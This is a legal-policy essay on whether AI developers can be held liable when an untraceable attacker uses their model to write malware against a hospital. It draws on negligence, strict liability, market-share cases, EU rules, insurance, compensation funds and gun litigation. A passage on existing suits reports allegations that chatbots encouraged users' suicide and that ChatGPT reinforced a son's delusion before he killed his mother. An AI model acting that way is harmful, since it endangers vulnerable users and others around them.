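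Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, expect many courts to hear claims over at least some kinds of misuse, partly because AI companies themselves acknowledge that misuse is possible. But they describe foreseeability as flexible. Judges sometimes call a harm unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair, and states may disagree about the liability of AI developers as they have about that of gun manufacturers.

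Some people in the AI industry want to exempt the makers of general models from liability altogether. Ramakrishnan cites a 2024 post by Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, who argued that only applications built for particular customers' needs should create liability. The argument is somewhat persuasive when someone else has changed the model. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a university carelessly retrains a model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient is harmed. He doubts that the original developer should pay unless it had reason to distrust the university.

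But Ramakrishnan considers total immunity indefensible both as a reading of existing law and as policy, though he does not try to settle how far liability for misuse should extend. In his other examples, immunity would excuse a developer that guarded its weights so poorly that an employee stole them, or one that gave a dangerous unreleased model to a partner it should have known was compromised. Nobody has built an application in either case, and there may be none in the hospital's case either if the attacker typed his requests straight into the model. Exempting the developer would then leave the hospital with a claim against only the attacker, whom it cannot reach.

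### Proving carelessness

If the judge lets the case proceed, the jury decides whether the developer took reasonable care. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a company that releases a model without carefully assessing how people might misuse it or adding reasonably effective safeguards. Someone then uses it to build a computer worm that he could not have built otherwise. They think the company is plausibly liable under existing law. Their example assumes that the attacker needed the model, which is the fact the hospital would find hardest to prove.

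Courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of carelessness, and a departure from industry practice also counts heavily against a defendant. Following the rules and customs of the industry helps a developer but does not guarantee that it will win, and a jury can find that a whole industry is careless. Choi suggests that courts might instead judge AI developers as they judge doctors, by whether they followed an established custom of the profession, since practices are still changing and experts disagree. That standard would make it difficult to find a developer careless merely for releasing a model's weights, because many established developers do so.

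The hospital would look for evidence of the developer's carelessness in the logs of a hosted model, or in the pre-release records of an open-weight one. Choi thinks that if the attacker has retrained the model so that it behaves very differently, the developer has a stronger argument that it could not have foreseen the harm.

### Strict liability for dangerous models

Under strict liability, the hospital would not have to prove that the developer was careless. Courts already apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that it should also cover frontier AI. The hospital would have to show that the developer's activity was abnormally dangerous and caused the harm. It would not need to find the attacker, but it would still have to show which model was used.

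According to Ramakrishnan, Weil argues that negligence law concentrates on precautions. A court can fault a developer for omitting a test or a filter, but not for harm that no known precaution would have prevented. An open-weight release could present this problem, since users can remove the safeguards no matter how carefully the developer built them.

Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be the careless act. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Similarly, a developer is unlikely to persuade a jury by arguing that it had no way to make its model safe if it released the model anyway. This argument works well in extreme cases, but it helps the hospital less if the model also has many good uses, because a jury may then find the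 release reasonable.

Existing doctrine makes it hard to hold developers strictly liable for misuse. Under section 20 of the Restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous only if it is not in common usage and a highly significant risk remains even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. Criminal misuse, such as an attack on a hospital, would not happen if everyone took reasonable care. For this reason, courts have generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous goods strictly liable for what buyers do with them. The requirement that the activity not be in common usage will also become harder to meet as more developers release models with similar abilities.

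A legislature could remove these obstacles, but it would have to define which abilities are dangerous. Ramakrishnan compares a model that can attack critical infrastructure on its own with one that finds flaws in sophisticated code and another that finds flaws only in simple code. The risk declines from one to the next, with no natural place to draw a line. Hospitals also need models that find flaws so they can repair their own systems. He thinks courts can weigh these benefits under negligence but not under strict liability.

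He also argues that negligence works better when a disaster would bankrupt the developer. In his example, a developer worth $5 billion faces a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of harm. Spending $10 million on safety would reduce the chance to 1%, $50 million to 0.5%, and $200 million to 0.1%. The most expensive option is best for society, because it cuts expected harm from $4 billion to $200 million. The table shows the developer's safety spending plus the damages it should expect to pay, assuming that a careless developer always loses in court and a careful one never does.

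| Safety spending | Chance of disaster | Total cost under strict liability | Total cost under negligence, if $50m counts as reasonable care | Total cost under negligence, if only $200m does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $100m | $100m | $100m |
| $10m | 1% | $60m | $60m | $60m |
| $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $50m | $75m |
| $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $200m | $200m |

A strictly liable developer spends $10 million, because it can never lose more than its $5 billion. Under negligence it spends $50 million if that is enough to satisfy the court, which supports Ramakrishnan's argument. But if the court requires $200 million, the developer goes back to $10 million and accepts the risk of bankruptcy. Changing the liability standard cannot solve this, because the developer's expected damages at $10 million of spending are only $50 million, and avoiding them is not worth another $190 million.

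Weil instead proposes awarding punitive damages in smaller cases that the developer can afford, so that it pays in advance for the risk of disasters it could never cover. This works only if smaller cases come to court and the victims can identify the model.

### Design defect

The hospital could bring a product liability claim, which focuses on the model rather than on the developer's conduct. Under the California jury instructions that Ramakrishnan quotes, the hospital would have to prove that the developer made or distributed the product, that the hospital suffered harm, and that the product's design was a substantial factor in causing it. The developer would then have to prove that the benefits of the design outweighed its risks. The jury would consider whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost.

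Shifting that burden to the developer would help the hospital, and the attacker's absence would not prevent the claim. However, no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product, although the federal trial court in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a teenager's suicide, treated a chatbot as one.

Even if a model is a product, it may have worked as its makers intended by writing good code, while the staff who should have reviewed suspicious accounts failed to do so. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence suits such a case better than product liability, because the jury can directly consider testing, monitoring and the choice of customers. Product liability also covers only sales and other commercial distribution. It would not apply if the attacker had stolen the weights, and it almost certainly would not apply if the developer had given them away without a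 commercial motive. But a company that releases weights to attract customers to its other services is arguably distributing them commercially.

### The suits so far

Ramakrishnan lists a dozen suits over harm from AI models, filed up to January 2026. Most concern chatbots that allegedly harmed their users, often by encouraging suicide. In two of the dozen, the victim was someone other than the user.

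In *First County Bank v. OpenAI Foundation*, filed in December 2025, the estate of a woman killed by her son alleges that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusion that she was conspiring against him. The son is known, but he also killed himself, so nobody can prosecute him. His conversations with the chatbot survived, so the estate has evidence of a kind that the hospital might lack. The cases also differ because the estate alleges that the model behaved badly, whereas the hospital's attacker got competent help with a crime he had already planned.

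*St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings*, from January 2026, is closer to deliberate misuse. Ashley St. Clair alleges that users of the social network X had xAI's Grok model produce sexualised images of her. She may know some of those users only by their account names, but she can show which model was involved without them, because Grok's own account posted images in reply to their requests. Neither case tests whether a developer owes a duty to the victim of an attacker who used its model in private.

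### Helping a wrongdoer knowingly

The hospital might also accuse the developer of aiding the attacker. Such a claim is much harder to win than negligence, because the developer must have knowingly taken part in the wrong. The US Supreme Court applied this requirement strictly in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). An Islamic State gunman had killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub, and relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an anti-terrorism law that allows claims against those who knowingly give terrorists substantial assistance. The companies knew that the group's supporters used their services. The Court unanimously held that this knowledge was not enough without conscious participation in the attack. It also found that communication services have no general duty to cut off customers who turn out to be using the services illegally.

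The Court ruled similarly on copyright on 25 March 2026. Music companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, after a monitoring firm sent it more than 160,000 notices linking its subscribers' network addresses to illegal file sharing. A jury awarded them $1 billion, according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). The Supreme Court reversed the finding of liability. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* (2026) quotes the opinion, under which a provider is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it intended that its service "be used for infringement". The copyright owner can prove that intent by showing that the provider encouraged the infringement or sold a service tailored to it.

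All nine justices agreed that Cox should win. According to Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, seven of them appear to have rejected the test appeals courts had used for over 50 years, under which knowledge plus a material contribution was enough for liability. Justices Sotomayor and Jackson would have kept that test but applied it more narrowly than the lower court had.

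On this reasoning, the maker of a general-purpose model would not be liable for aiding the hospital's attacker, even if it knew that some customers wrote malware, but someone who retrained a model for criminals and advertised it to them could be. Because the test depends on the provider's intent, it is no easier to meet when the wrongdoers cannot be traced.

Neither ruling decides the hospital's negligence claim, which rests on state law and does not require intent. Judges who are reluctant to recognise a duty may still find *Taamneh* persuasive. The hospital would answer that Twitter and Cox carried what their users sent, while the developer's model wrote the malware.

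### Whether liability discourages developers from looking

Ramakrishnan warns that even negligence liability can discourage developers from learning about their models' dangers. A test that reveals a danger also creates evidence that the developer knew of it, which can lead to punitive damages. He points to similar behaviour among makers of toxic substances. Strict liability would not solve the problem, because developers would still prefer that nobody could link their models to the harm.

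Van der Merwe and colleagues' argument about foreseeability supports this warning, because it means a company's public statements about misuse can help a victim sue it. But general warnings about malware are now so common that staying silent would protect a developer very little. The results of tests on its own model are more sensitive, because they show what the developer knew when it released that model.

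Developers have nevertheless published some damaging results. Ramakrishnan himself reports that OpenAI said in June 2026 that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI was already facing several lawsuits over ChatGPT. Testing can also help a defendant, and OpenAI cited its safety tests and a published scorecard as evidence of reasonable care in its answer to a suit by the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself. These examples show that liability does not stop all disclosure, but they don't show how many tests developers never ran or kept to themselves.

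Developers that intend to release a model whatever the tests show should have the strongest incentive to remain ignorant. A developer that would fix a problem benefits from discovering it, because the fix makes an attack less likely and a court less likely to find the developer careless. Courts can reduce the advantage of ignorance by treating a failure to test as careless in itself. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures go further and impose extra damages on developers that fail to investigate and disclose harm, or that do not hire independent evaluators. He doubts that this would be enough, and concludes that the law must also require developers to investigate risks before any harm occurs.

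### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, settles some of the questions that remain open in the United States. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability is not reduced because a third party's act also contributed to the damage. The manufacturer can try to recover money from the third party, but if that party cannot be traced, the manufacturer bears the whole loss.

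This rule would help victims of the hospital attack less than it might appear. The directive's example is a third party who exploits a cybersecurity weakness in a product, which describes the hospital's vulnerable software better than the AI model the attacker used. To win against the model's developer, a claimant would first have to show that the model was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A model that writes malware on request might be defective in this sense, but criminal use alone would not be enough to prove it.

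Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so the hospital group's $200 million loss would remain a matter for national law. Injured patients could claim, and a court can order a developer to disclose evidence to them. If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. Patients would still need to know which developer to sue before they could use these rules.

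The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a model would therefore be exempt, while a company that builds the volunteer's model into a commercial product would be liable for defects in it. Supply is commercial if the supplier charges a price or takes users' personal data for purposes beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A company that releases free weights to promote its paid services is a harder case, and a licence that restricts how people may use or share the weights may take the model outside the exemption anyway. If the exemption applies and the attacker used the model directly, an injured patient has no claim under the directive against anyone who supplied the model.

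## Causation, damages and compensation when the misuser is unknown

Whichever kind of claim the hospital brings, it must connect its loss to a particular developer. Without the attacker's confession or computer, it must show that this developer's model helped to write the malware, and that the attack would not have happened without that help. In a negligence claim, it must also show that the developer's carelessness made a difference, since a careful developer might have released a model that helped the attacker just as much. The hospital must usually show that each of these facts is more likely true than not.

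### What the hospital can prove

The hospital's evidence is strongest when the attacker used a hosted model under a false name, because its investigators can ask the main hosts to search their logs for the malware's code. If a long, distinctive passage appears in both the malware and a host's logs, that is good evidence that the code came from that host's model. A match of a few routine lines is weak evidence, because many models would write them in much the same way. The logs may also show whether the model's help mattered. If the attacker spent three weeks pasting in broken code and the model repaired it each time, a jury could infer that he needed the model. A jury could hardly infer this if he asked only for things he could have copied from a public website. This evidence is lost if the host deletes its logs, so a duty to keep them would help victims as well as regulators.

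If the attacker bought access from a reseller, investigators may still be able to tell from the logs which model wrote the malware. Proving that the model made a difference is harder, because nobody may be able to tell which of the account's requests came from the attacker. Closing the account for any reason would have cut off the attacker, at least until the reseller opened another, so the developer would have a weak excuse if it said that its filters had flagged the account because of somebody else.

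If the misuser downloaded the model, there are no logs to search. The hospital has the malware and perhaps some signs that an AI model wrote it, but many models leave similar signs. Ramakrishnan warns that this difficulty gives developers an incentive to release models openly, but thinks negligence law partly offsets it because a jury may find the riskier form of release careless. Strict liability has no such offset, and even in a negligence case a jury can make that finding only if the hospital knows which developer to sue.

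Even a developer whose model wrote the malware can argue that the attacker would otherwise have used another model. This argument gets stronger as the model ages. If open-weight models trail the best closed models in cyber skills by six or seven months, then a year after a model's release an attacker could probably have downloaded an equally capable one. The attacker is the person who could best say whether he would have done so, but he cannot be found.

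### When courts accept weaker proof

A negligence claim requires a link between the careless part of the defendant's conduct and the injury, which scholars call "tortious-aspect causation". According to Ramakrishnan, Gabriel Weil expects this requirement to defeat many negligence claims against AI developers. If a developer skipped a round of safety tests, the victim would have to show that the tests would have led it to withhold the model or add a safeguard. That is hard to show about a system whose inner workings nobody fully understands, and Weil counts this difficulty as a reason for strict liability.

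Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the burden of proof when it would shut out a whole class of victims with plausible claims. When a company fails to warn of a danger, for instance, some judges let the jury presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is wrongful because it makes a particular kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may find that the act caused it. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain chose not to search for a sailor who had gone overboard and had last been seen more than five hours earlier. The appeals court awarded full damages without proof that a search would have saved him.

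Juries usually decide carelessness and causation in a single verdict. Ramakrishnan thinks this makes it easy for a judge who has seen strong evidence of carelessness to let a case proceed on thin evidence of causation. One of his examples is a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that the attacker might have been able to carry out without the model. He speculates that under strict liability, where victims need not prove carelessness, judges might dismiss more of these cases.

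These precedents would help the hospital most against a host. If the logs show that filters flagged the attacker's account nine times and nobody acted, a judge would probably let the jury decide whether closing the account would have prevented the attack. The precedents would help much less if the attacker used a downloaded model, because the hospital may not know whose model it was, whereas the sailor's family knew whose ship he had fallen from.

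### Suing several possible culprits

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards the same man, and a shot hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell which hunter had fired it. California's Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he had not, and held both liable for the whole injury when neither could. The hospital could use this rule if investigators narrowed the source of the malware to two models and both developers had been careless. The rule would not apply if one of them had taken reasonable care, or if the attacker might have used a third model.

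In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, Mosk (1980) adapted the hunters' rule for a case in which about 200 companies might have been responsible. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a synthetic oestrogen, to prevent a miscarriage, and Sindell later developed a tumour. So many years had passed that she could not find out which company had made the pills. Five companies were involved in the appeal, and the court would not apply the rule unchanged because the company responsible might well not be among them.

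Mosk, writing for a 4–3 majority, used each company's share of sales to measure the chance that it had made the pills. Sindell said that Eli Lilly and five or six other companies had made 90% of the DES on the market. If so, the chance that another company had made the pills was only 10%. A victim who sued companies with a "substantial" share of the market could therefore recover damages from each in proportion to its share, unless the company proved that it could not have made the pills. One company had already left the case by showing that it began making DES only after Sindell was born.

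Suppose 1,000 women each suffer a loss of $1 million, and one company sold 30% of the DES. It pays $300,000 to each woman, or $300 million in all. Its pills probably injured about 300 of them, so it would have paid roughly the same total if every woman had known whose pills her mother took. But in any single case, there is a 70% chance that the company is paying for an injury caused by another firm's pills. Justice Richardson objected to this in his dissent, adding that victims could pick and choose their targets. Mosk thought it fairer for negligent companies to bear the loss than for an innocent victim to bear it.

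The DES companies had relied on one another's testing and promotion, but Mosk held that this did not make each of them liable for all the harm the drug had done, because producers in many industries learn from each other in this way. The hospital would probably fail for the same reason if it argued that developers were jointly responsible because they had copied each other's safety practices.

### Why market share suits pills better than models

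The calculation works for DES because the companies all used an identical formula. One company's pill was as dangerous as another's, so shares of sales were a fair estimate of shares of harm. AI models differ in how well they write malware and how often they refuse to. Suppose investigators have no idea which of three models was used against the hospital, but they know how often each contributes to attacks of this kind:

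| Developer | Share of the market | Share of attacks | Pays by market share | Would pay by share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% | $120m | $20m |
| B | 30% | 30% | $60m | $60m |
| C | 10% | 60% | $20m | $120m |

If damages are divided by market share, developer A pays six times what its contribution to attacks would justify, and developer C pays a sixth of what its contribution would justify. C also has little reason to improve. If it adds a safeguard that prevents $10 million of harm, its damages fall by only $1 million, because its rivals were paying the other 90%. AI models are not identical, and New York's highest court rejected a market-share claim against gun makers partly because guns are not identical either.

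A court would also have to define the market. Mosk counted only DES sold to prevent miscarriage. A court dealing with malware could count subscriptions, requests for code or downloads, and each measure would favour a different developer. None would count the copies of an open-weight model that people pass among themselves. In theory, a court could give more weight to models that readily write malware in tests, but attackers may be running retrained copies that behave differently.

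Sindell knew that DES had injured her, but the hospital may not know whether its attacker used an AI model at all. Dividing the whole loss among AI developers in such cases would make them pay for attacks that people carried out without AI.

The hospital has a better argument against a host that should have kept logs but did not. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard. California's Supreme Court made the motel disprove causation, partly because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. Mosk distinguished that case from Sindell's because the passage of time was the main reason nobody could identify the maker of the pills. Missing logs are more like the missing lifeguard than like evidence lost over time. The comparison is harder to extend to open-weight models, because a jury may find that the developer had good reasons for a release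 that leaves no logs.

### The attacker's share of the bill

Suppose the hospital proves all this and the jury finds the developer careless. The developer will still argue that the attacker is far more to blame. Under the traditional rule of joint and several liability, that would not reduce what the developer owes, because a victim can collect the full sum from any wrongdoer. Many states have replaced this rule, at least in part, with several liability, under which each wrongdoer pays only for its own percentage of the fault. Any fault the jury assigns to the attacker then reduces what the developer owes, and the hospital never recovers that share.

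Georgia's statute requires juries to consider the fault of everyone who contributed to the harm, whether or not the victim could have sued them, so a jury can assign fault to an unidentified person. In the leading case, *Couch v. Red Roof Inns*, Georgia's Supreme Court allowed juries to divide fault between a criminal attacker and a property owner who had failed to prevent the attack (*Who Owes How Much?*). Utah's Supreme Court likewise held that juries can divide fault between careless and intentional wrongdoers (Justia, 2012).

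Under section 14 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability*, a defendant who is liable for failing to protect someone from "the specific risk of an intentional tort" (quoted in Indiana Courts, 2013) must pay the intentional wrongdoer's share of the damages as well as its own.

Suppose the jury assigns 90% of the fault for the $200 million loss to the unidentified attacker and 10% to the developer. In a state with several liability, the developer pays $20 million and the hospital bears the other $180 million. Under section 14, the developer owes the full $200 million and can try to recover $180 million from the attacker if anyone finds him.

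Lewis Brisbois' *Applications of Joint & Several Liability in CA Personal Injury Lawsuits* explains that California's Proposition 51 applies to non-economic damages, such as compensation for pain. A careless defendant pays only its own share of these damages but can still owe all of the economic loss. If a developer were 10% at fault, an injured patient could therefore recover all of her medical bills from it but only a tenth of her award for pain.

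The choice of rule also affects how much the developer will spend on safety. The $1.5 million safeguard discussed earlier reduces the hospital's expected loss by $1.6 million a year. If the developer would otherwise be found careless every time, the safeguard saves it the full $1.6 million under section 14, but only $160,000 under several liability if its share of the damages is a tenth. Because a deliberate attacker will usually look much guiltier than a careless company, several liability gives the developer the weakest incentive in cases where its job was to guard against a crime.

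Section 14 can be harsh on a developer that made one small mistake and has to pay for everything the attacker did. But it would not apply to a developer whose only fault had nothing to do with cyberattacks. And if the jury found the hospital 20% at fault for leaving known weaknesses unrepaired, the hospital would still bear 20% of the loss.

### When the developer cannot pay

Holding the developer liable for the whole loss achieves little if the loss exceeds its assets. Compulsory insurance could increase the money available to victims. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer worth $5 billion might cause a $200 billion disaster. Suppose the law requires the developer to insure against liability beyond its own assets, and the insurer checks how much the developer spends on safety, then charges exactly what it expects to pay out. The table shows safety spending plus expected damages under strict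 liability, for three amounts of money available to victims.

| Safety spending | Chance of disaster | $5bn available (no insurance) | $25bn available | $50bn available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $100m | $500m | $1,000m |
| $10m | 1% | $60m | $260m | $510m |
| $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $175m | $300m |
| $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $225m | $250m |

An uninsured developer spends $10 million on safety. With $25 billion of insurance it spends $50 million, and with $50 billion it spends $200 million, which is the best amount for society. It switches to $200 million once coverage reaches $37.5 billion, so in this example the insurance can fall far short of the possible loss and still give the developer the right incentive. The insurance would not fully compensate the victims, because even $50 billion covers only a quarter of a $200 billion disaster.

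Insurance can reward safety spending only if insurers can judge how safe each developer is, and nobody has much data on AI catastrophes. If every developer paid the same premium, spending more on safety would not lower it. Insurers also pay only when victims can show which model was used. Victims of open-weight models therefore rarely win, so premiums for those models might be low. Weil favours compulsory insurance and would require more cover for models with more dangerous abilities, according to a talk announcement from Harvard College (2026). Such a requirement could prevent a volunteer or a university from releasing a capable model, even if the model's expected benefits exceeded its risks.

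Some disasters would be too large for any insurer. For these, Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, relies on punitive damages in smaller cases. He gives the formula in a post for AI researchers, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. The punitive award to one victim is

S = N × (Cₚ / Cₜ) × (Eₚ / Eₐ).

N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate. Cₚ is the victim's loss, and Cₜ is the total compensable harm that the developer's conduct could be expected to cause. Eₚ measures how much precautions against this victim's injury also reduce the risk of disaster. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of disaster, Eₚ is 1, and if they cut that risk by only 10%, it is 0.2. Eₐ is the average of this measure across all compensable harms.

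Suppose releasing the model created a one-in-1,000 chance of an attack on the power grid causing $500 billion in damage that nobody could pay for. The expected uncompensable harm, N, is then $500 million. If the model could be expected to cause $1 billion of compensable harm, the hospital's $200 million loss is a fifth of that. If its injury is typical (Eₚ = Eₐ), the hospital receives a fifth of N, or $100 million, in punitive damages on top of its $200 million in compensation. If precautions against hospital attacks do only half as much as average to protect the grid, the punitive damages fall to $50 million.

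Weil intends these awards to add up to N. But if N is $500 million and only a quarter of the compensable harm leads to successful claims, the developer pays only $125 million. The formula could correct for this by counting only the harm likely to reach court, but somebody would have to estimate that amount too.

N is also difficult to estimate. Weil suggests that evaluators work through possible routes to catastrophe and estimate whether a model could take each one and how likely it would be to do so. The total would be a minimum, because the evaluators might miss some routes. Jurors would have to judge the risk as a reasonable person would have seen it at the time of release, ignoring what they had learned from the attack. Two honest experts could easily differ by a factor of ten, which in the hospital's case would change the award from $100 million to $1 billion.

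Courts currently reserve punitive damages for outrageous conduct, such as reckless indifference to other people's rights, so judges or legislators would have to change the law to adopt Weil's scheme. Weil also concedes that the scheme deters only disasters associated with smaller, more likely incidents. Misuse meets this condition fairly well when the same weakness in a model helps both extortionists and people who want to attack a power grid, but poorly when a single group plans one very large attack and does nothing to attract attention beforehand.

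### Funds that pay without finding a culprit

A compensation fund can pay victims even when nobody has identified the wrongdoer. In Great Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau (MIB) compensates people hurt by drivers who cannot be traced. Under its *Untraced Drivers Agreement* (2017), the MIB pays what a court would have awarded if the missing driver would probably have been liable. MIB guidance treats a driver who gave false details as unidentified, a position similar to that of the hospital's attacker, who used an invented name.

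The agreement covers property damage more narrowly. MIB pays for damage caused by an unidentified vehicle only if it has also paid somebody for a significant injury in the same accident. A significant injury is one that results in death, at least two nights in hospital or at least three outpatient sessions. A £400 excess and an overall cap also apply. A fund with similar rules would compensate the hospital's injured patients but pay the hospital little or nothing.

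MIB also pays nothing that a victim can recover from someone else. Park Square Barristers give the example of a passenger hurt in a crash that was 90% the fault of an unidentified driver and 10% the fault of the passenger's own driver. The passenger can claim the full amount from his own driver, so MIB owes him nothing. If an AI fund worked this way alongside section 14, a developer found 10% at fault would still owe the hospital $200 million and would have just as much reason to be careful. The fund would pay when nobody could identify the model or show that its developer was careless.

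Motor insurers finance the Motor Insurers' Bureau (MIB) through a levy and pass the cost on to drivers who buy insurance. MIB's *Business Plan 2026* puts the levy at £533.1 million for the year. Its *2024 Annual Report and Accounts* records 14,712 new hit-and-run claims that year. MIB paid more than £400 million to over 34,000 victims of uninsured and hit-and-run drivers, and recovered only £17.8 million from uninsured drivers and its counterparts abroad.

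A driver who is never found pays nothing, so the scheme does not deter him. But insurers have a reason to get uninsured drivers off the road, because fewer claims mean a smaller levy. In 2024 two enforcement programmes sent 961,844 letters to drivers suspected of having no insurance, and 627,053 of those drivers took action. Claims involving uninsured drivers have fallen from 25,000 a year in 2004 to about 9,000, although the decline has recently stalled. Hit-and-run drivers are much harder to write to, and new hit-and-run claims fell by only 2% in 2024.

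MIB also wants the right to recover its costs from the manufacturer when a fault in a self-driving vehicle causes a crash. An AI fund could have a similar right against a careless developer if investigators identified the model after the fund had paid.

In the United States, the owner or operator of a facility that spills oil is liable for the clean-up and the damage. If that party is unknown or refuses to pay, a federal fund can cover the cost, according to EPA's *Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund*. The fund held $9.6 billion at the end of the 2024 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025). That would cover 48 losses the size of the hospital's, but less than 5% of a $200 billion disaster. Most of the money came from a tax on each barrel of oil. The tax, then nine cents a barrel, expired on 31 December 2025, the IRS confirmed.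 The fund also receives interest, penalties and costs recovered from polluters, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Oil Pollution Act (OPA) Frequently Asked Questions*.

The tax did little to prevent spills, because careful and careless companies paid the same amount per barrel. The incentive to be careful comes from the liability and penalties that an identified polluter faces. A flat levy on AI developers would have the same weakness, and it would be harder to decide what to charge for. A levy on paid use would fall on hosts, who keep the best evidence, and would miss developers who offer their models as free downloads. A levy on the computing power used in training would reach both, and legislators could set a higher rate for models that did badly in safety tests.

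It is usually obvious that a car has hit someone or that there is oil on a beach, but it may be impossible to prove that a cyberattacker used an AI model if he downloaded it. A hospital would need that proof to claim from a fund that covered only attacks carried out with AI. A fund for all serious cyberattacks would avoid this problem, but if AI developers alone financed it, they would also be paying for attacks in which no model was used.

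## What firearms law shows about makers and criminal users

American gun makers have fought lawsuits like the hospital's for decades. A shooter may be unknown, dead or penniless, and police often fail to find the gun, so victims have sued the companies that made or sold it. The companies have won most of these cases, first in state courts and later with help from Congress.

### Seven shootings and one recovered gun

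In January 1995 relatives of people killed with handguns sued 49 manufacturers in a federal court in New York. Four years later a jury heard claims against 25 manufacturers over seven shootings. Courts had established who was to blame for five of the shootings, but the culprits probably could not pay damages. Police had recovered only one of the seven guns.

The jury in *Hamilton v. Accu-Tek* awarded damages over only one of the shootings, that of Stephen Fox. According to the trial judge (Weinstein 1999), Fox was 16 when a friend shot him in Queens and left him permanently disabled. About six weeks earlier, Fox had watched the friend buy a small black handgun from the boot of a car. The friend later testified that he could not remember how he got the gun. Police found a .25 calibre cartridge case at the scene but never found the weapon.

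Weinstein had dismissed the claim that the guns were defective, which left the claim of negligent marketing, that the manufacturers had sold their guns so indiscriminately that they supplied an underground market. The families' experts said manufacturers could have refused to supply dealers who had no proper shop, banned sales at gun shows, and cut off dealers whose guns kept turning up in crimes. A former Smith & Wesson executive agreed that these measures were feasible, because manufacturers already cut off retailers who advertised below the agreed price. Since 1985, Sturm, Ruger had let its distributors sell only to dealers with stocked shops, and the jury did not find it negligent.

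Weinstein adapted market-share liability to guns. If the evidence showed who had made a gun, that company would owe all the damages. If it showed only the gun's class, such as .25 calibre pistols, the negligent manufacturers would pay according to their shares of sales in that class. If it showed neither, they would pay according to their shares of all handgun sales.

The jurors deliberated for six days and repeatedly reported that they were deadlocked, according to Reason's *Lucky Shot* (1999). They found 15 manufacturers negligent but held only nine of them responsible for any of the shootings. They put the losses of Fox and his mother at $4 million and divided part of that sum among three companies:

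| Manufacturer | Share of the handgun market | Damages |
|---|---|---|
| American Arms | 0.23% | $9,000 |
| Beretta | 6.03% | $241,000 |
| Taurus | 6.80% | $272,000 |

The family would have received about $522,000 and borne the other 87% of the loss. The manufacturers' ballistics expert had named five companies that could have made the gun, and Taurus was not among them. The percentages were also shares of all handguns, because nobody had produced separate figures for .25 calibre pistols.

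### Why New York's highest court rejected the claim

The federal appeals court asked New York's highest court whether the manufacturers owed the victims a duty of care and whether a jury could divide liability by market share. In *Hamilton v. Beretta Corp* (2001), the New York Court of Appeals answered no to both. The federal court then ended the case in the manufacturers' favour, as Hausman reported in the trade press.

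The New York judges applied the usual rule that nobody has a duty to stop other people's wrongdoing. Exceptions depend on a relationship with the wrongdoer or the victim, such as a landlord's relationship with tenants, and that relationship also limits how many people can sue. A duty to everyone whom a criminal might shoot would have no such limit. The manufacturers were also far removed from the crime, because a gun usually passed through a distributor, a dealer and several owners, and sometimes a thief. The husband of one of the original plaintiffs was killed with a revolver that a burglar had stolen from its lawful owner two weeks earlier.

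The judges also found that the families had not shown that better marketing would probably have prevented the shootings. The proposed restrictions would have cut off many honest dealers, and the families had no evidence that particular kinds of dealer supplied a disproportionate number of crime guns. The judges said a manufacturer might have a duty to stop supplying distributors that it knew, or had reason to know, were regularly selling to traffickers.

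A footnote reports that in 1998, 1.2% of dealers accounted for over 57% of the crime guns that the ATF, the federal firearms agency, traced to dealers still in business. Those figures could have helped the families, but a dealer might have many traces because it was crooked, because it sold a lot of guns lawfully or because thieves had robbed it. Manufacturers could not easily tell which, since the ATF did not tell them why it traced a gun or what it found. Even the families' law-enforcement experts thought manufacturers should not investigate traffickers themselves, because doing so might endanger undercover officers.

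The judges rejected market-share liability because the guns and the manufacturers' sales practices differed, so a manufacturer's share of sales was a poor measure of its blame. They added that the loss of the gun alone did not justify abandoning ordinary proof of causation. They also noted that Weinstein estimated careless marketing had increased the risk by only 33%, yet assessed damages as if it accounted for all of the risk. Under the approach they suggested, Fox and his mother could have recovered only about $172,000, even if they had won on duty and market share.

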